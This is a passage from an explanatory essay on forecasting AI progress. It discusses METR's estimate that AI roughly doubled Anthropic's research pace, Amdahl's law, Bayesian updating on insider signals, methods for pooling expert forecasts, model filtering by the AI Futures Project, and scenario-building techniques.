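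METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. METR also suspected that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If Anthropic was partly catching up, that might explain why the estimate shrinks when other companies' models are included. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and that the index had at times understated gains in practical usefulness.

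### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power did grow, but it had been growing all along. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers other possible causes, such as a hiring spree, a large supply of new data or a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it lasted.

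METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project took from the investigation.

The 80% is less well supported than the 1.9. An argument by elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers can't see how METR got there from "AI probably matters most". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added, in the statement ETV Bharat printed, that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

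Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

### Why 12-fold and twofold can both be true

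Even if every employee is right about a 12-fold gain, the company can be moving only about twice as fast. Here is an illustration with an invented share. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of the work 12-fold and does nothing for the other 40%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 days for the unaided part and 60/12 = 5 days for the rest, 45 days in all. The whole runs

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12) = 2.2

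times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after a computer designer who pointed out how little extra processors help when part of a program can't be split among them. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of the work.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 6-fold on that share | 12-fold on that share | Instant on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
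| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |

If AI speeds up 60% of the work, doubling the gain on that share from 6-fold to 12-fold moves the company from 2.0 to 2.2 times its old pace. Employees could therefore report accurately that their productivity had doubled since the summer, while the company sped up by only about 11%. By contrast, if AI began to help with choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the share rose to 90%, the same 12-fold gain would make the company 5.7 times as fast. A forecaster who wants early warning of faster progress should watch what researchers still have to do themselves more closely than their productivity estimates. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share, and the formula assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster.

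In practice developers also do extra work because it now takes little effort. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Some of the increase is probably the low-value code that also inflates AI's share of the total. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, a commenter doubted that this could explain much of it. He argued that developers at good organisations remain responsible for what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a long way, but neither side had data on quality.

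The average may also mislead. If nine people in a poll say 3-fold and one says 93-fold, the mean is 12-fold. It is unclear whether outliers skewed the Slack polls this way, but a median would have guarded against it.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "leads", 26% in August 2026, is too narrow for the formula. It counts work that AI does mostly by itself under supervision and leaves out tasks that a researcher leads with AI's help. METR's interviewees attribute most of the acceleration to that help. With the 26% figure, the formula gives a speedup of only 1.3 times, even with a 12-fold gain on that share.

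The index has a stated definition and a series of dates, which makes it more useful than a poll. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model's errors about who led a task might lean the same way every month. Such a bias would distort the level more than the trend, unless newer models also rate more generously. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the last part of the work may well be harder to automate than the first quarter was, and a curve fitted to a few months of data can't show that.

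### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and which findings depended on the missing material. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be so, although METR also warned that much of the private evidence was open to several interpretations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got a verdict without the evidence, and shows why this matters by comparing two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central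 estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic had a reason to care whether its progress had doubled in speed, because its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

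Days later, Anthropic changed its position. It warned in the 2 November version of its share prospectus that it might be approaching the threshold, and said in the 10 November version that the threshold should count as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The policy covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that research sped up in those eight days.

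This episode complicates the theory that laboratories exaggerate their progress. The staff polls gave numbers far above the measured pace, but in its official August statement the company gave an estimate towards the low end of what it privately thought possible. A forecaster should ask why each number was given. An employee answering a quick Slack poll has no reason to be conservative, while a company whose policy imposes duties at a factor of two has a reason to keep its estimate below that.

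Some critics doubt that outsiders can verify such reports. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* answered that nobody outside had seen the original date or would see the new one. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. When nobody can audit a company's claims, it is sensible to trust a statement the company could be sued over more than the same statement in an essay. METR's access adds a check that neither statement has.

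### Evidence from outside the company

Public data can test some of what insiders report. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration had an ordinary technical cause, so a steeper trend is not by itself evidence that AI has begun to improve AI. METR's argument therefore needs the internal evidence about causes as well as the graph.

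Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, in the middle of the period that METR used as its baseline. The baseline pace therefore already includes any boost they gave Anthropic before October 2025, and the doubling is in addition to that boost.

Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's public one do not match well on recent progress. In May, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, as he reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, since coding and multi-step work matter more for AI research. But that emphasis also makes it a poor guide to AI progress in general, because a company that concentrates on coding will appear to progress faster on it.

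Other laboratories may not be speeding up in the same way. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. OpenAI's models could be getting better at research in ways its chosen tasks don't measure, or Anthropic could be ahead in using AI for its own work. METR has studied only Anthropic in this depth, so applying the twofold figure to the whole industry assumes that other laboratories are similar.

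## Updating a probability when a signal arrives

A forecaster who has judged a source and checked its claim still has to decide how far to move. Bayes' rule, which dates from the eighteenth century, gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

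new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

In this example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory is progressing much faster than one would guess from its public models. Both signals in the table are invented.

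| | Company head makes an optimistic remark | Researcher makes a costly, specific disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if progress is fast | 90% | 30% |
| Chance if it is not | 60% | 6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 5 |
| New odds | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 |
| New probability | 27% | 56% |

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such laboratories, 200 would be fast and 800 would not. The heads of 180 fast laboratories and 480 others would make the remark, so 27% of the laboratories whose heads make it would be fast (180 out of 660). Disclosures would come from 60 fast laboratories and 48 others, so 56% of the laboratories that disclose would be fast (60 out of 108). The remark barely changes the forecaster's estimate because the company head would probably have made it even if the laboratory were not fast.

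The absence of a signal should also change the probability. If this habitually optimistic head gives an interview and says nothing of the kind, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, and the probability falls from 20% to 6%. If no researcher discloses anything, it falls only to 16%, because such disclosures are rare in any case. If forecasters raise their estimate after each signal but never lower it when signals are absent, the estimate will drift upward even when the evidence as a whole does not support a rise.

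The forecaster can then use the result to update the chance that a milestone arrives by a given date. Suppose a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if progress is fast, and a 10% chance otherwise. Its overall chance starts at 22% and rises to 26% after the remark or 43% after the disclosure.

### Guessing the two likelihoods

The forecaster has to estimate these likelihoods and can start from past behaviour. If a company head predicted imminent breakthroughs in 12 of 20 earlier interviews, all when progress was ordinary, 60% is a reasonable guess for the probability of the remark given ordinary progress. For a rare event like the disclosure, the forecaster can list the reasons it might happen even if progress is ordinary and add up their probabilities. These might be 3% for an honest misreading of the data, 2% for a quarrel with management and 1% for a wish for attention,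 a total of 6%.

A mistake in that small number changes the updated probability a lot. The next table keeps the chance of the disclosure at 30% if progress is fast and varies the chance if it is not.

| Chance of the disclosure if progress is not fast | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 71% |
| 6% | 5 | 56% |
| 12% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 30% | 1 | 20% |

A larger error about the company head's remark has less effect on the forecast. If the forecaster uses 60% when the right figure is 70%, the result is 24% instead of 27%. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how often a striking signal would appear in an ordinary year.

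That question has to cover everyone the forecaster might have heard from. Suppose the 30% and 6% apply to one researcher, but 20 people know as much and any of them could have spoken. Even if progress is ordinary, the chance that at least one would make such a disclosure is 71%. The ratio drops from 5 to 1.4, and the forecaster's probability of fast progress ends at 26%. If she also knows that the other 19 kept quiet, the lone disclosure becomes evidence against fast progress, since about six people would be expected to speak if progress were fast. These figures assume that the 20 decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, so they serve only as a warning about how misleading one dramatic leak can be.

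It also helps to estimate the likelihoods before the signal arrives, so that an exciting headline can't sway them. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters said how particular results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would give a 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster 18%. They would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected AI to master that benchmark by 2027. Answers like these imply a likelihood ratio. Someone who would go from 10% to 20% after a result is treating that result as 2.25 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

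People should update only a little on news they expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi repeats his complaint that people should have updated before METR's report. He is right about anyone who already believed Anthropic, but less fair to people who thought the company might be exaggerating, because they didn't know whether an outside investigation would support its claims.

### Ten colleagues who agree

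Suppose ten employees each make an optimistic remark with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ten ratios gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to 94%. The ten remarks, which are easy to make, would then far outweigh the disclosure that required a sacrifice. The multiplication is valid only if the remarks are independent, meaning that once the forecaster knows whether progress is fast, one employee's remark doesn't help predict another's. Remarks from colleagues who share a cafeteria and a chat channel aren't independent.

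Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much dependent sources are worth in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Imagine n people who estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance, the usual measure of spread, by n. If they are correlated, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) times larger than that, so the n estimates are worth only

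n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten colleagues with a correlation of 0.5 count for 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred count for 1.98, and no number of them can ever count for more than 2.

If the ten remarks count for 1.8, the combined ratio is 1.5^1.8, about 2.1, and the forecaster goes from 20% to 34%. The formula is only a rough guide here, because Clemen and Winkler's result is about errors that partly cancel when someone averages numbers, whereas an employee either makes a remark or doesn't. Nobody has measured the correlation among laboratory staff, either. A correlation of 0.3 would put the forecaster at 43%, and one of 0.8 at 29%, so even a poor guess gives a much better answer than 94%.

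The exact method is to take the signals in order and estimate how likely each one is given those before it. Once one member of a team has called progress fast, a teammate might agree 95% of the time if it is fast and 90% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.06. The chances that the teammate disagrees in public are then 5% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5. Dissent within a close group is therefore much more informative than agreement.

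A diagram helps a forecaster keep track of more than a handful of signals. One such diagram, a Bayesian network, uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, prefer this way of representing influences to simpler models that treat variables as independent or nearly so, and they note that a network can take in new evidence as it arrives. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. A forecaster reading insiders' statements may need only a sketch, with arrows from the public benchmarks and the company's private results to each employee's opinion.

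The forecaster in the sketch could easily count a public trend twice, because the 20% presumably already reflects the public benchmarks. An engineer who says that progress is fast and cites METR's published time horizons adds almost nothing, however senior she is, but she would add something new by saying that an unreleased model is well above that trend. Successive reports can also overlap. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi pointed out. Someone who had already updated in September should have updated again in November only because METR's figure was higher and METR was more independent.

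Forecasting methods can be dependent as well. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. Between 2022 and 2023, the median survey forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. But survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw the release of ChatGPT, and many of them read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a single method provides but much weaker than three independent confirmations. Sarma and colleagues add that the methods share significant limitations and that influential models have had little independent validation.

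### Pooling several experts

The signals are often themselves probabilities, which the forecaster has to combine into one number. If four experts give a milestone chances of 2%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the result depends heavily on how the forecaster pools them.

| Method | Pooled forecast | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | One expert probably has the right model, and nobody knows which |
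| Geometric mean of odds | 19% | All four are competent, and none is recklessly extreme |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 10% | The experts hold different evidence that points the same way |
| Weights from test questions | 38% | The test questions resemble the real one |

If exactly one of the four is right and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the milestone is the plain average. This assumption fits disagreements about how the world works, such as whether automated research will accelerate itself or stall.

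To take the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster multiplies the four experts' odds (0.02, 0.25, 0.43 and 1.5), takes the fourth root, which is 0.24, and converts it back to a probability of 19%. This method is consistent with Bayes' rule because pooling before or after an update gives the same result. Suppose a signal arrives with a likelihood ratio of 5, and all four experts accept that ratio. The geometric mean gives 54% whether the forecaster updates the pooled number or asks each expert to update first. The plain average gives 66% if she pools first and 55% if the experts update first, even though the information is the same in both cases.

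However, one very confident person can change the geometric mean a lot. If the sceptic said 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would fall from 19% to 6%, while the plain average would stay near 28%. AI has produced enough surprises that a forecaster should hesitate to give one person's near-certainty that much influence. She can exclude any opinion below, say, 1% or above 99%.

Pushing a pooled probability toward 0 or 1, known as extremising, can make sense when the people polled have seen different evidence. Suppose two researchers both start at 20% and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Each now estimates 56%, so the average is also 56%. Someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of 0.25 × 5 × 5 = 6.25, or a probability of 86%. But if both researchers saw the same piece of evidence, 56% is right, and extremising would count that evidence twice.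 Insiders at one company mostly see the same evidence, so forecasters should rarely extremise their pooled forecast.

The direction in which the adjustment pushes the forecast also matters. In the table, raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 lowers the forecast from 19% to 10%, although three of the four experts gave at least 20%. If all four started from 20%, each expert's move away from 20% reflects their evidence, and those moves nearly cancel. Bayes' rule would then give 17%, even if the four had completely separate evidence.

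Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, proposed in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) weighting experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, the experts usually give the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below her lowest value, one above her highest and nine in each of the two ranges between. Experts get more weight for good calibration and narrow ranges, and an expert whose calibration is poor enough can get no weight at all. In the invented example, the expert who said 2% failed the test and got no weight. The others got weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the pooled forecast is 0.1 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 38%.

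Cooke's method suits questions such as next year's benchmark scores or revenue, where similar questions have already resolved. It is harder to justify for AGI, because accuracy over a year has been of little help in identifying who is right about the long run. Without good test questions, a forecaster could use the geometric mean with limits on extreme opinions, calculate the plain average as a check, and report both if they are far apart.

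### Keeping only the runs that fit

Bayes' rule also works on a distribution of dates, as in the AI Futures Project's update of November 2026. The group forecasts with a computer model whose inputs are uncertain. It draws a value for each input, runs the model and records when each milestone arrives. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of dates for each milestone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) placed full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, in large part because it forecast that AI would speed up research less before then. METR's investigation at Anthropic later produced evidence about the size of that speedup.

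Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They didn't change the model or the ranges of its inputs, but kept only the runs that matched that speedup in November 2026. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for a run that matches and 0 for a run that doesn't. Suppose that, of 1,000 runs, 20 reach a milestone by February 2027, 30 match the measured speedup, and 15 do both. Filtering then raises the chance of reaching the milestone by February from 2% to 50%.

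In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, only three months after the forecasters published it. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because runs that reached 1.7 by November had typically been accelerating more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

The group also tried simpler methods. Most of them extend a recent trend without assuming that automation will make it steeper.

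| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's self-reported productivity | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the linear trend partly because it lets automation speed up further progress, and partly because its surviving runs start from a higher level. In the median run, AI already had the research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) of a median human researcher by September 2026. Somebody can check this implication, and it is somewhat at odds with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own. However,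 a company might let a model advise on experiments for some time before trusting it to choose them.

The four simpler methods are not separate confirmations, because they rely heavily on a short stretch of data from Anthropic. Two of them also use the staff's own productivity estimates, directly in the last row and through the December date for the capabilities index. That date assumes the estimates are accurate. It becomes July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, because the whole speedup would then have happened within twelve months. For the last row, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too bullish but think an exponential trend may be too cautious. Their overall forecast, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive sometime in 2027, is looser than the filtered result. thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance for 2027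 somewhat below 50%.

### When the evidence surprises the model

Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest in the group, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026 was less than 4%. Filtering the runs doesn't show how surprising such a speedup would be, because it would produce a median whether half of the runs survived or one in a thousand did.

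The surprise is evidence about the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident that the model was roughly right. A speedup that large had a 4% chance under the model, and she thought that if the model was wrong, the chance would be 20% under some other account of AI progress. Her odds on the model were 4 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 0.04/0.20, or one fifth. The new odds are 0.8 to 1, so her confidence in the model falls to 44%. It would fall further if the chance under the model were below 4%.

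February 2027 is the median only if the model is right. If she gives the filtered model 44% of the weight and thinks the simpler trends leave a 10% chance of the milestone by February, her overall chance is 0.44 × 50% + 0.56 × 10%, or about 28%. A weighted average is suitable here because the two accounts differ on how the world works. Distrusting the model doesn't justify returning to its old dates, because those dates were wrong in that they predicted too little acceleration, and the simpler methods also gave dates from 2027 to 2028.

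The surviving runs also pose a practical problem because they come from the edge of the model's range, where unusual combinations of inputs produced a high speedup. The modellers chose the input ranges to describe plausible futures and probably gave less thought to whether the most extreme combinations made sense.

The measurement could also be wrong. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times implies a speedup from AI of 1.24 to 2.6 times. METR reported that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. A filter set at 1.7 is therefore more precise than the estimate supports.

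How much this matters depends on how much a forecaster trusted the model. Suppose the model gave a 40% chance to a true speedup of about 1.2 and a 4% chance to one of about 1.7. Suppose an investigation like METR's would report 1.7 one time in ten if the truth were 1.2, and four times in ten if the truth were 1.7. Multiplying each chance by the matching probability of that report gives 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 for 1.2 and 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016 for 1.7. A forecaster who fully trusted the model should still think 1.2 more likely, by two and a half to one.

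Lifland and colleagues instead took METR's estimate seriously and looked for what was wrong with their own model. Their highly preliminary analysis of its inputs and structure did not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main result. Their decision to question the model is defensible, since METR had seen inside the company and the model had not been tested on this quantity before. Greenblatt was surprised too, having expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

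### Other causes of the same measurement

The update also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Tadepalli (2026) argues that people accepted this too quickly. He had written an explainer that largely agreed with METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli notes that it did not do so for experiments. He thinks faster growth there is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive will want them to run more experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If that effect multiplies with the others, the others need to account for a factor of about 1.5, rather than METR's full 1.9.

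This makes METR's result more probable even if AI's own contribution is modest, which lowers the likelihood ratio. But Tadepalli's argument also partly supports METR. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a company can't raise its spending on experiments above trend forever.

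Tadepalli also doubts the size of the productivity gains. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, well below the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, then under Greenblatt's model Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than lose its frontier models. Tadepalli suspects the researchers would reject those trades. He adds that the wording of the polls may inflate the answers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might not claim to be 1,100% more productive.

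OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the agents, but overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. One reason it could be larger is that, as he describes the question, the alternative was an older model, GPT-5.2. The answers would then measure the gain over earlier AI, while Anthropic's polls measured the gain over having no AI.

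### Moving one link at a time

Tadepalli also disputes which probability should change. METR measured progress toward automating AI research but collected no evidence on whether automated research would quickly produce AI that beats the best experts at nearly everything. People who expect that step to take a long time often think AI would still lack data from fields outside AI research, and nothing in METR's findings should change their minds.

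Suppose evidence like METR's raises the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%. Someone who thinks the more general AI would then have a 50% chance of following before 2028 should raise its overall probability from 10% to 30%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should go from 2% to 6%. Both forecasts triple but still differ by a factor of five. To resolve that disagreement, the two forecasters need evidence about what happens after automation.

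Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's updates have been so asymmetric. He points out that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, although he and others had assumed that DeepMind's internal models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a laboratory with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. This evidence is modest, because DeepMind's internal models may have been better than he thought, or the other laboratories may still be well ahead in private. It should still move a forecast in the opposite direction from METR's report.

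Internal data from OpenAI and Google may do so as well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real research work than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

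A forecaster who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 60% has to ask how likely those figures would be if one is coming that year, and how likely if it isn't. If she thinks they are half as likely when one is coming, she should drop to 43%. But the figures come from OpenAI, and only one company has to reach the AI Futures Project's milestone. If that makes her think the figures are 80% as likely instead of half as likely, she should drop only to 55%.

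## Building alternative scenarios from the signals

The signals of autumn 2026 point in different directions. METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Tadepalli questioned how much of the speedup was due to AI, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run.

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI around 2028 if the acceleration leads to further acceleration and around 2044 if it stalls, but she can't tell which will happen. The average is 2036, but she doesn't expect AGI to arrive that year in either case, and someone who prepares for 2036 will be about eight years late or early. Two scenarios, each with its own date, describe her opinion better than any single year.

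### From disagreements to cases

Building scenarios starts with listing the questions on which the signals conflict, a much shorter list than one of the signals themselves. METR's finding about Anthropic and Naam's about OpenAI form a single entry, which is whether AI-driven acceleration is general or particular to one company. Ten frightened employees may add nothing to the list if they give no evidence about dates.

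The forecaster picks the two or three most important uncertainties from this list. An uncertainty qualifies if experts can't settle it and a different answer would lead to a very different future. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the real disagreement about AGI to three uncertainties: whether larger versions of today's models will be enough to reach it, how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level at key tasks, and how quickly it will spread through the economy. People's answers also affect what they want done. Those who think larger models are enough expect AGI by the early 2030s and call for urgent safety work, while those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later and worry about preparing too much.

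The forecaster then combines the answers into scenarios, drops any that contradict themselves, and writes each remaining one as a chain of causes rather than just an outcome. For example, a scenario in which AI progress slows in 2028 might go like this: reinforcement learning already takes up most of the training budget, so companies can't keep raising its share, so each new model improves less, so investors pay for fewer data centres, so progress slows again. A reader who doubts the scenario can point to the link they reject. Each link also suggests a signpost, an observable event that would make this scenario more probable than the others. Each signpost needs a date, because otherwise nobody can say that it failed to appear.

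### Two axes

The best-known shortcut is to draw the two most important uncertainties as crossing axes and describe the future in each of the four corners. It grew out of work at the oil company Shell, where in the early 1970s planners led by Pierre Wack got managers to think through a sharp rise in oil prices before the shock of 1973. Consultants, several of them from Shell, later turned that approach into the two-axis method. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* uses the speed of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce as its axes.

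The three uncertainties that Sarma and colleagues identify include two that suit such a diagram.

| | The economy adopts AI slowly | The economy adopts AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves gradually | Little changes soon | Modest improvements change much of the economy |
| AI improves very rapidly | Laboratories race ahead while outsiders see little | Laboratories and the economy change together |

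The evidence from autumn 2026 seems to fit the lower left corner best. Progress at Anthropic had doubled, the strongest models were unreleased, and employment had hardly changed. Insiders' signals matter most in this corner because outsiders would have little other evidence.

The method's main weakness is treating the two uncertainties as independent. Sarma and colleagues note that people who expect gradual improvement generally think ability and adoption move together, and if they are right, two of the four corners are very unlikely. The Forum's axes may have the same problem, because faster AI progress makes workers' skills outdated sooner. The diagram also shows every corner at the same size, however likely it is, and can't show a third uncertainty, such as whether anyone will slow development on purpose.

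### Grids, trees and official sets

A grid can handle more uncertainties. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how officials and more than 70 experts built a first set of scenarios in 2023. They chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. Choosing scenarios for variety is a good way to broaden people's thinking, but a scenario's inclusion is then not evidence that it is likely.

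The 2026 update uses six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The office describes five of them. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" and continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

In a branching tree, the forecaster asks the questions in sequence, and each answer can change the probabilities for the next question. This makes a tree the easiest form to combine with probabilities. But trees can become too large, since ten yes-or-no questions lead to 1,024 endings. They also handle reversals badly. If a company stops training in March and starts again in June, the forecaster can't answer "yes" or "no" to whether it paused without having set a minimum length for a pause in advance.

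Published scenario sets differ in the slowest progress they include. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They describe four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judge all four plausible. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The British set has no scenario in which progress stalls. Even in "Slow Burn", AI in 2030 is better than in 2026 and writes nearly all code. Sarma and colleagues consider another AI winter plausible but don't develop it in detail.

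Deliberate slowdowns are harder to find. In "Slow Burn" progress slows because of limits on computing power, data and current designs, and in "Open Frontier" it slows because conflict disrupts supply chains. The British set leaves out the UK government's own policies so that officials can test them against the scenarios, but that reason doesn't apply to decisions by American companies. Three months after the set appeared, the head of Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down.

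Official scenario sets can age quickly in other ways. The OECD's paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The review's previous edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates by November because AI was advancing faster than an annual report could follow.

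### One detailed storyline

Some forecasters instead follow a single path in detail. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through the near future, going month by month in the later part of the scenario. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without help from AI. The factor rises to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August, as each model helps to build the next.

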